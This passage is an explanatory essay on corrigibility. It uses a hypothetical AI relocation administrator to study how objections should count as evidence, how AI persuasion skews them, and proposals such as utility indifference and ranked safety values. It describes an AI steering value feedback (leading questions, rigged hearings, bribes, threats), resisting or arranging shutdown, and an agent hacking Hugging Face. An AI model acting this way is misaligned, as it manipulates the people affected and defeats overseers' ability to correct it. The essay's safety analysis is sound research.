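Demski's main example is language learning. Children learn to speak correctly, and some end up better at it than their teachers, even though no source they learn from is always right. Teachers make mistakes, dictionaries contain errors, and nobody can state all the rules of grammar.

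Demski wants a system to be able to reinterpret feedback it has already received. When people call something weird, they may mean it is unusual or it is bad. When they say they don't understand, they often mean they don't approve. Suppose the administrator has answered hundreds of letters saying "I don't understand the plan" by sending out leaflets. Once it learns what the writers meant, it should be able to reclassify the letters as objections.

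He also wants people to be able to criticise how a system reached a conclusion, even when they can't show that the conclusion is wrong. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't handle such criticism well. Suppose the administrator gives four hypotheses 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the top two assume that attachment to a place is just habit. The residents convince it to reject the 40 per cent hypothesis because of that assumption. When it rescales the others to add up to 100, the 30 per cent hypothesis rises to 50, even though it makes the same assumption. A system that learned from the criticism would lower its confidence in both.

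Demski proposes that every part of the system be open to criticism. If a separate module decided how to respond to feedback and nobody could correct that module, its errors would remain. In the administrator's case, the proposal would let residents challenge the extrapolation procedure itself.

Demski acknowledges large obstacles. People would need to see inside the system well enough to judge its reasoning. The system would have to interpret early feedback in good faith, or it could distort later corrections. Even running some hypotheses to evaluate them might be dangerous. His first design is a hierarchy of systems that choose at random among fairly good options instead of always taking the best. It doesn't yet let the system reinterpret feedback as he wants. Residents may also find it much harder to judge a learning rule than a sea wall. The proposal may not solve the problem of fully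 updated deference, because a system could decide that it had learned enough at every level.

### A procedure for the administrator

The administrator doesn't need a complete theory of learning to respond sensibly to the crowd. It could take these steps:

1. Record forecasts before each announcement. They should cover who will object, how many, for what reasons and for how long. They should also include the chance of a few broad kinds of surprise, both on the known explanations and on the catch-all.

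2. Score the forecasts. Suppose the administrator makes 20 independent forecasts with 90 per cent confidence and 12 come true. If its confidence had been justified, it would expect about 9 bits of surprise in total, but it gets about 28. After a score this bad, it should go back to doing as it is told, as Milli and colleagues' robot does when it fails their test.

3. Locate the misfit. The administrator should first make sure that it counted the crowd correctly and knew what else the residents could have done. It should then check separately which people came, when they came and what they asked for. It shouldn't conclude that the residents are erratic just because its own hypotheses can't explain them.

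4. Ask for reasons. Open questions should come before any list of options, since a list can only contain reasons the administrator has already thought of. Someone the residents trust should do the asking. The administrator can then vary one part of the proposal at a time to see which part they object to.

5. Widen the model and test it on something new. The administrator should add the reasons it has heard, reread the old letters and votes in their light, and keep some probability for the catch-all. The crowd can't serve as a fresh test of a hypothesis that the administrator devised to explain it. But if the residents mainly object to an AI deciding for them, they should accept a wall that their own council chooses, even one lower than the administrator would have built. If they come for the switch again after the council has chosen, the list is probably still too short.

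## Whose objections count, and what if the system has influenced them?

Ten objections are much stronger evidence than one only if the objectors reached their views separately. Suppose the coastal administrator is 90 per cent sure of its plan, and each letter of protest is 1.5 times as likely if the plan is wrong as if it is right. Ten letters from residents who have never discussed the plan have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so confidence in the plan should fall to about 14 per cent. But if the letters are ten copies of one leaflet, and residents sign any leaflet they are sent, the ten count as a single letter and confidence should fall only to 86 per cent.

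Most protests are somewhere in between. If the ten writers live on three streets, and the neighbours on each street talked until they agreed, the administrator has roughly three independent objections, and its confidence should be about 73 per cent. A copied letter can also be evidence, for example when someone received five leaflets and chose to sign only the one about the graves. Support should be discounted in the same way. If 5,000 residents back the move after reading the administrator's brochure, their support may count as little more than one opinion.

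### Small groups, private knowledge and hidden motives

A total can also hide a small group that bears most of the harm. Suppose 400 of the 40,000 residents belong to fishing families, and 5 per cent of everyone else will object whatever happens. If the plan suits the fishing families, 20 per cent of them object, which brings the total to 2,060. If it ruins them, 80 per cent object, and the total is 2,300. Bad weather on the day of the march could hide that difference. Within the fishing quarter, the rate of objection is four times as high if the plan is ruinous, so the administrator needs to count there separately.

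One objection from someone who knows something the administrator doesn't can be stronger evidence than many other objections. A retired surveyor might have photographs of the inland site under water. If her objection is 20 times as likely when the plan is wrong as when it is right, it is stronger evidence than seven of the independent letters combined. But if a thousand people then object because they have seen her photographs, their objections add very little evidence about the flooding.

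Some people will object to get a better deal. Suppose that, without them, 60 per cent of residents would object to a wrong plan and 10 per cent to a right one, a ratio of 6. If 30 per cent of the residents who would otherwise stay silent complain about either plan in the hope of more compensation, the figures become 72 and 37 per cent. The ratio falls to just under 2, which makes sincere objectors less credible too. The administrator could avoid much of this by fixing the compensation in advance and paying objectors and supporters the same.

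A rival might also organise the opposition. A sea-wall firm, for example, could pay for a chatbot that urges residents to sign a petition against the move. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this kind of campaign on 14,779 people in the UK. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most didn't produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

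So a long petition may reflect a good campaign more than a change of opinion. The signers may still be sincere, since many of them may have held the same view silently for years, and the firm's claims could still be true despite its profit motive. The administrator should check the claims and compare these towns with places the campaign didn't reach.

### Does this give every minority a veto?

Yudkowsky wanted ruling out a future to require less agreement than steering everyone into one, and even less when people want to rule out only a narrow range of futures.

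The stakes can justify giving objections more weight than support. In the earlier example, the move was worth +10 if right and −30 if wrong, so the administrator had to be more than 75 per cent sure to continue. If she starts at 90 per cent, three independent letters of objection, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, are enough to stop it. Equally informative letters of support would cancel them one for one. Objections get their extra weight from the harm a mistaken move would do, not from being better evidence than support. If the wall were likely to fail this winter, waiting could be the more harmful mistake, and it might then take more opposition to stop the move than support to begin it.

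If objections can block a plan, a determined minority could block anything. A dozen hotel owners could stop a wall that would protect 40,000 people, and slaveholders could have stopped abolition. This is a strong argument against a rule that lets a fixed number of objectors halt any plan. Yudkowsky's rule is harder to exploit, because it weighs extrapolated wishes and gives muddled opposition less weight. It would also require much more agreement to rule out every wall, as the hotel owners want, than to rule out one ugly design. But the owners could get the same result by rejecting one design after another, so someone would have to keep track of vetoes over time.

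As with the visitor from 1800, it also matters whose life an objection is about. A resident who refuses to leave her own house is asking for less than one who refuses to let her neighbours leave. This doesn't settle every case, since a family that stays may need a road, a school and rescue boats that everyone else pays for.

A rule that gave everyone a veto might permit almost nothing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine a similar rule for a single person whose preferences can change. Under this rule, an AI may adopt a policy only if every version of the person who could emerge would like it at least as much as having the AI do nothing. In some of their examples, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

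### When the system can change what people want

Carroll and colleagues use several versions of one person because an AI can affect which version the person becomes. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he then values each further exposure at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after two exposures and positive from the third. Similarly, an administrator that tried to maximise residents' satisfaction might talk them out of loving the harbour, because people who don't miss it are easier to please.

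Carroll and colleagues classify CEV as a "privileged reward", meaning the AI judges everything by one set of preferences that someone has decided is correct. This removes the incentive in Bob's case if the chosen preferences are his original ones, but it doesn't rule out influence. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his ambition turns him into someone who objects, so a system can also create objectors by doing what people wanted.

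Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop with how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. The administrator could use the same baseline and ask who would be objecting if it had never spoken to anyone. But if it answers from its own model of the residents, it relies on the model they dispute.

### Cake or death

A system that learns its values from people may have a reason to influence what they teach it. Armstrong (2015) calls this motivated value selection in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. He imagines a machine that gives equal probability to the view that it should bake cakes and the view that it should kill people. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can ask someone which is right before choosing.

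A badly designed machine uses its current values to judge what it will do after hearing the answer. If it asks, it will end up making one cake or causing three deaths, with equal probability. It currently gives each cake and each death half a point, so asking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

A better design judges later actions by the values the machine will have when it takes them. Under this design, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the machine asks. But suppose it predicts that the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth only 1, while not asking is worth 1.5 because the machine remains split 50–50 until someone tells it the answer, so the machine avoids asking. If cakes were easier to produce, it would instead try to get someone to say "cake".

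An administrator that can relocate people easily but struggles to build walls could have the same incentive, and might hold its public hearing while the fishing fleet is at sea. Armstrong lists other methods, such as choosing whom to ask, asking them when they are tired, and using leading questions. In extreme cases, a machine could bribe or threaten people, or take over the channel and answer its own questions.

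His remedy extends conservation of expected evidence from facts to goals. For every candidate goal u, action a and fact h,

E[P(u is correct | h, a)] = P(u is correct | h)

The machine's actions must not change, on average, the probability it will later assign to each goal. So a machine that knows it will hear "cake" must already value cake. This must hold given any fact h, because otherwise the machine could still avoid learning something like "the right goal is whichever is harder", which favours neither cake nor death overall but would leave the machine with the harder job.

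Armstrong doesn't know how to build such a machine in general. He also extends utility indifference from shutdown to changes of goal, but acknowledges that the resulting machine might have no reason to maintain the channel through which people correct it.

### What silence is worth

Earlier, when residents had an 80 per cent chance of objecting to a wrong plan and a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a right one, silence raised the administrator's confidence in the plan from 90 to 98 per cent. Now suppose that objectors lose their relocation grants, and that fear cuts both chances tenfold, to 8 and 0.5 per cent. Silence is then 92 per cent likely if the plan is wrong and 99.5 per cent likely if it is right, so it is nearly worthless as evidence and raises confidence only to 91 per cent. An objection is still as strong a sign of a wrong plan as it was before, because it remains 16 times as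 likely if the plan is wrong.

Changing who gets asked can have a similar effect. If the administrator finds jobs elsewhere for its loudest critics and then surveys whoever is left, the results will look reassuring whether or not the plan is good.

Persuasion is harder to spot, because people who have changed their minds will sincerely say that they agree.

### How far can AI shift people's views?

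In the largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK discuss 707 political issues with AI models. They estimated that the most persuasive setup would move people by 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with laypeople, professional canvassers and champion debaters in 18,978 conversations, and found AI more persuasive than all three groups. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader. If 60 per cent of the coastal residents opposed the move and the administrator converted 48 per cent of those opponents, only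 about 31 per cent of residents would still oppose it. Their conversion would be poor evidence that the move was right. The 707 issues in the earlier study were politically balanced, so the models were often persuasive on both sides.

These effects fade. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of one model's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months. Views of political candidates seem harder to move. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment with over 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Supporters of Kamala Harris moved almost 4 points towards Donald Trump after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points the other way. Roughly a third of the effect lasted a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*,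 a commentary on the experiment.

AI can also change how people reason about right and wrong. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that favoured either following rules or producing the best consequences. People moved towards their chatbot's way of thinking, and the change lasted at least two weeks. In a second experiment with 274 Americans, the rule-based chatbot made people think more in terms of rules, which predicted less support for new policies that the chatbot had never mentioned. An administrator might therefore change how many people object to the move without discussing it.

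*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a smaller study of 53 people, found that the shift in moral judgements grew over two weeks and that participants didn't realise the chatbot was trying to persuade them. But *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, found that people often returned towards their original preferences when they received different advice.

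Most of these results come from short conversations with volunteers, often paid, about matters less personal than losing a home. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, suggests that people with extreme views may hold them more firmly when a chatbot disagrees. But the administrator could talk to residents every day for ten years, and nobody knows whether these effects build up with repetition.

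### When does an explanation help?

An explanation makes the remaining objections better evidence if it persuades more people when the plan is right than when it is wrong. Suppose an engineer shows objectors the sea wall, and 60 per cent of them withdraw if the plan is right but only 10 per cent if it is wrong. A remaining objection is then 2.25 times as likely if the plan is wrong (0.9 / 0.4), and a withdrawal is 6 times as likely if the plan is right (0.6 / 0.1). If the administrator instead argues its own case and persuades 55 per cent when it is right and 48 per cent when it is wrong, those ratios fall to about 1.16 and 1.15, so neither a remaining objection nor a withdrawal is much evidence.

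Residents may not be able to correct for this themselves. In the comparison with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion depended on how many factual claims a speaker made, accurate or not. People who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel lied to. A good explanation should therefore give residents something they can check, such as the wall itself, instead of a long list of claims.

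If the administrator explained nothing, it would hear many objections based on simple mistakes about the wall. It can instead record people's objections before it explains and again afterwards, so that the explanation doesn't erase the original evidence.

### Keeping objections usable

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. This warning cut the change in people's views by about half, without significantly lowering their trust in AI generally. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for made no significant difference. The researchers didn't test whether a warning makes people resist accurate explanations too. A rival could try to use warnings for that purpose, since *Perceived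 Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 people, found that suggesting a model is biased makes it less persuasive.

Slowing the AI down helps too. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human-length messages sent at human speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. It was still quite persuasive, so the administrator should also wait several months after its last conversation with residents before asking them to decide. By then much of the persuasive effect may have worn off, though people may also have forgotten some good reasons they heard.

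Armstrong's list of tricks is a good reason to have someone else run the vote. An independent body should write the questions, choose the date and draw the sample at random, and the ballot should be secret so that nobody risks a grant by objecting. *DeliberationBench* (2026) suggests a further check. It compares how chatbots change people's opinions with how opinions change in deliberative polls, where a sample of the public discusses an issue with balanced information. If the administrator moved residents' opinions in a very different direction from such a poll, that would be a reason to distrust their agreement.

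The administrator could also measure its influence by staying out of some randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Suppose 55 per cent of residents object there, but only 30 per cent do where it has argued for the move. The gap could mean that it explained the plan well or that it is good at persuasion. To tell which, it could send only the engineer to a third group of neighbourhoods. If objections there also fall to about 30 per cent, the facts about the wall probably changed people's minds. If they stay near 55 per cent, the administrator should base its update on the 55 per cent figure.

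## Should the system stop whatever it concludes from the objection?

An objection can be a reason to stop even if it barely changes what the system believes. Suppose a surgeon is 95 per cent sure that a patient would later be glad of an operation, and the patient's refusal lowers this only to 94 per cent. The surgeon still must not operate, because a competent adult has the authority to refuse.

The residents of the coastal towns might claim the same authority. If their objection counts only as evidence, the administrator decides how much it counts, using the model of them that they dispute. If the objection has authority, the administrator must stop even when confident that stopping is a mistake. The administrator's own figures may also be enough to justify a temporary stop.

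### The value of a pause

In the off-switch example, where the move was worth +10 if right and −30 if wrong, an administrator that was still 89 per cent sure after a press valued carrying on at about 5.8 and stopping for good at 0. But suppose the administrator can pause, at a cost of 1, and find out for certain whether the plan is right. It then goes ahead only with a good plan, which is worth

0.894 × 10 − 1 ≈ 7.9

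Pausing loses the administrator 1 point but avoids a 10.6 per cent chance of losing 30. Pausing is therefore better by about 2 points, even though the press lowered the administrator's confidence by only one percentage point.

This assumes that the inquiry never makes a mistake, that the loss from delay is at most 1, and that the administrator can resume the move afterwards and will drop it if the inquiry finds against the plan. If the inquiry is right only 90 per cent of the time, whether the plan is good or bad, the pause is still worthwhile, with a value of about 6.7. It stops being worthwhile when the inquiry is right less than about 82 per cent of the time.

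The press itself adds very little to this result. Before anyone objected, when the administrator was 90 per cent confident, pausing was already worth 8 and carrying on only 6, so it should have checked its plan then. The objection may still make the inquiry more accurate, since the people at the switch can tell the administrator what to look into.

The calculation also does little to protect against an overconfident system. With these payoffs, pausing has the higher expected value only if the administrator puts the chance of error above about 3 per cent. An administrator that was 99 per cent sure it was right would value carrying on at 9.6 and pausing at 8.9, so it would carry on even if it had badly misjudged the residents.

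### When delay does the damage

Some delays do far more than 1 point of harm. Suppose the sea wall may fail this winter, and carrying on would get people out in time. If there is a one-in-five chance that a storm during the pause does 40 points of harm, the expected harm from pausing rises from 1 to 9. Carrying on is then slightly better than pausing, by the administrator's own figures.

An abrupt halt can also hurt people. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) consider an AI that receives a shutdown signal while it is constructing a building. If it lets go of the heavy machinery at once, it may endanger anyone nearby. If it first takes down everything it has started, parts of the AI will have to keep running for hours or days.

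A stop rule therefore needs an emergency exception, but the administrator is badly placed to decide when there is an emergency. It is trying to move people because it expects the wall to fail, and the same expectation makes every delay look dangerous. The exception would be safer if it depended on something other people can check, such as a tide gauge reading and an assessment by an engineer the council appoints. It could also be narrow, letting the administrator evacuate the houses behind the weakest stretch of wall during a storm warning but not demolish them.

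### Why the stop might not depend on belief

Designers have to choose a stop rule before they know how good the system's judgement will be. Suppose they expect only 70 per cent of the administrators that report 89 per cent confidence after a press to be right. Letting them carry on would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 on average, so the designers should make all of them stop, even though each administrator would calculate that carrying on was worth 5.8. With these payoffs, a binding stop is better whenever more than a quarter of the systems that people try to stop are wrong, however confident those systems are.

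For Soares and colleagues, a corrigible AI accepts correction and shutdown. It also doesn't deceive or manipulate its creators, it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and it builds only systems that are corrigible too.

Like Arbital, they doubt that uncertainty about goals is enough to produce this behaviour. An AI told to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants are more satisfying, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

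Soares and colleagues are also sceptical of penalties for lying or for blocking the off switch. An AI with a reason to deceive its programmers would look for ways to influence them that the penalty's definition didn't cover. They compare adding such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather build an AI that has no incentive to deceive its programmers or block the switch.

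### Utility indifference

Utility indifference, one of the remedies Carey tried in his games, is meant to remove the incentive. It sets the AI's reward for shutting down after a button press so that the AI expects the same score whether or not the button is pressed. If the reward is too small, the AI will try to prevent the press, and if it is too large, the AI will try to cause one, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm people.

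Let U_N be the AI's normal goal and U_S a goal that rewards shutting down safely. After a press, the AI pursues U_S and also receives a correction that depends on its earlier action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The second term cancels the score the AI expects from shutting down, and the first replaces it with the score it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. Soares and colleagues prove that the AI shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't accept even a tiny loss in expected score to make a press more or less likely.

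But a serious side effect of the correction is that, until someone presses the button, the AI chooses as if it believed nobody would. Suppose an AI administrator can move all the coastal residents at once, which is worth 10 if nobody interferes and −20 if people stop it halfway, with families in one place and their hospital in another. Moving them street by street is worth 9 if the administrator finishes and −1 if people interrupt it. The residents have announced that they will press the button, and the administrator thinks this is 80 per cent likely. An ordinary expected-value calculation gives −14 for the first plan and 1 for the second. But an indifferent administrator compares 10 with 9 and moves everyone at once.

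For the same reason, the AI won't accept the slightest inconvenience to keep shutdown working. If it writes new software for its cranes, it won't spend an extra minute making them respond to the off switch.

It may even arrange for people to shut it down when things go badly. In one example from the paper, an AI gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. But if the AI builds a small arm that presses the AI's shutdown button when the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, and the AI values this at 10.

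An indifferent administrator would misuse the evidence in objections in a similar way. In the earlier case, calm would raise its confidence from 90 to 98 per cent. The administrator plans as though there will be calm, so it values the move at about 9.1 before finding out whether anyone objects. The move is worth only 7.95, even if the administrator obeys every press. It would therefore choose the move over a stronger sea wall that was certain to be worth 8.5 and that nobody would oppose. The better people are at spotting bad plans, the more reassurance the administrator takes from assuming they won't object.

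Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical presses of the off switch might stop the AI from arranging its own shutdown. The AI's neglect of the switch looks harder to fix, because it results from the compensation. They wanted an AI that shuts down on request, neither prevents nor provokes the request, builds only successors that do the same, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. In 2015 they knew of no design that met all these requirements.

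### Corrigibility as the only goal

Indifference is meant to keep an AI's main goal from conflicting with shutdown. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) instead propose an AI whose only goal is to help certain people, its principals, understand, guide and correct it. It would shut down without resistance and ask for advice before doing anything irreversible.

In one of their examples, the AI finds a refrigerator door open. Its principal can easily undo the mistake if the AI closes a door that was meant to be open, but food may spoil if the AI leaves the door open and that was an accident. The AI therefore closes the door and tells the principal. An administrator that reasoned this way would put off demolishing the harbour for as long as it could.

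Potham and Harms also suggest that corrigibility may reinforce itself, because a mostly corrigible AI would help people find and fix its remaining faults. They propose testing whether this holds as language models grow from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, but they report no results.

The danger is that such an AI would serve anyone who became its principal. In another example, a principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. The AI refuses and offers accurate history instead, which Potham and Harms count as a failure of corrigibility. To prevent abuse, they want certification for principals, audits and legal liability. They also want technical limits on some harmful actions, even when the principal commands them. These limits would make the proposal safer, but an AI that refuses some commands no longer has its principal's control over it as its only goal.

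The proposal also does little for the coastal residents. The government put the administrator in charge, so the government would probably be its principal. If officials wanted the move to continue, a perfectly corrigible administrator could continue it while the residents tried to reach the switch. It would listen to them only if the government told it to or if doing so helped the government keep control.

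### Ranking safety above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent an ordinary task but ranks it last among five values. Waiting for human approval comes first, followed by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, and avoiding irreversible effects. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for violating a safety value.

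For example, waiting for approval might score +1 and acting without it −1, both multiplied by a weight of 100. Acting without approval lowers the administrator's score by 200 points compared with waiting, while the move can add at most 10. This penalty is much larger than the 6-point penalty for overriding people in the off-switch example, which a plan worth 50 points would outweigh. It works only because the task's value has an upper limit.

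Nayebi proves that in a single decision the AI will always wait, however often people make mistakes and whatever information each side has. It would wait even where Garber and colleagues found that an ordinary AI has good reason to bypass a perfectly rational human. For longer sequences of decisions, Nayebi gives an upper limit on the chance of a violation when the AI has learned its values imperfectly. Designers still have to measure things like truthfulness and irreversibility accurately enough for that limit to be low.

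Proving that the AI obeys doesn't prove that it does good, since Nayebi shows that a corrigible AI can be harmful on average and that a beneficial AI can be incorrigible. The guarantee that people benefit from a single decision also needs conditions like Carey and Everitt's, which are that people reliably stop the AI when continuing looks worse than stopping, and that shutting it down is worth at least zero on average. But residents may be too tired or frightened to press the switch, and shutting the AI down may do serious harm if the sea wall is about to fail.

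The condition for a useful guarantee of benefit is even stricter over many decisions. As long as nothing has gone wrong, the task's worst expected value must be at least as high as the most a single decision can be worth. A long relocation would hardly meet that condition, because some weeks inevitably go worse than others.

### What developers tell their models

The companies that build today's leading models also have to decide how much a model may rely on its own view of what people want. In October 2026, OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how its GPT models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should understand human intentions and values, and use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, but that instructions are still ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. *Inside our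 approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, but not one its models should pursue on their own. An AI that acted on humanity's extrapolated volition would be pursuing such a goal.

OpenAI's new Model Spec does permit some extrapolation. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage instructing GPT to consider how users might respond to new information or a chance to think more carefully. For example, GPT might warn someone who is about to send an angry email that they may regret it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of their eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made". Isaiah Berlin made the same complaint about people who claim to speak for someone's "real" self.

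In a smaller example, a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. GPT should ask whether the user wants to make an exception or wait a little before deciding. Simply placing the order would ignore the earlier request, but refusing outright would take it too far. Likewise, the coastal administrator could tell the residents what it expects them to want later and then let them choose.

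The Spec is stricter about attempts to stop the model. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a new rule requires GPT to remain corrigible, and no instruction in a conversation can override that rule. GPT may be wrong even when it is confident, and its judgement doesn't take precedence over the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for governing it. It must cooperate when authorised people pause, correct, replace or shut it down. If it disagrees, it should raise its concerns through proper channels where they exist. It may not hide information or evade monitoring, even indirectly.

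This gives authority to an instruction to stop, whatever the model concludes from it, but only if it comes from someone with the right to give it. A resident who is neither a user, a developer nor part of OpenAI would have a weaker claim. The Spec requires explicit permission for side effects that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. But 日本時事新聞 reports that users can now override this rule, so a government using GPT to plan the move would have more say than the people it was moving.

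Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue, which Mowshowitz contrasts with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. A rule about stopping is easier for outsiders to test. A model guided by good character might cope better with a situation the rules don't cover, such as a half-finished relocation, but it is harder to predict how it will respond to an order to stop that it thinks is wrong.

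Neither approach guarantees how a model will behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. The update followed growing scrutiny after one of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are right for several reasons, so a model learns little from them about hard cases.

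### Who should control the stop?

A binding stop can prevent a mistake, but it can just as easily protect one. Slaveholders would have used such a stop to block abolition, and the hotel owners might persuade the government to use it to block a move that most residents had come to want.

The power to stop the administrator is weaker than the power to command it. Someone who can only stop it can't order it to persecute anyone, and people can still pursue a reform without its help, as abolitionists did. But once the towns depend on the administrator for water, power and hospitals, anyone who can stop it can threaten to cut those off.

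The towns could limit this danger by dividing the authority. For instance, any large group of residents might pause removals for 30 days, while a longer halt would need the agreement of the council and an independent court. The administrator would keep the water and hospitals running during a pause but couldn't restart removals itself. A limit on the number of pauses would keep the hotel owners from calling one pause after another.

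The council and the court could still decide wrongly, and the residents would then miss a move they would have been glad of. With the payoffs above, a binding stop loses 10 points each time the administrator was right and saves 30 each time it was wrong. The case for a binding stop therefore depends heavily on how often such systems are wrong when people try to stop them, and nobody yet has a track record for estimating that.
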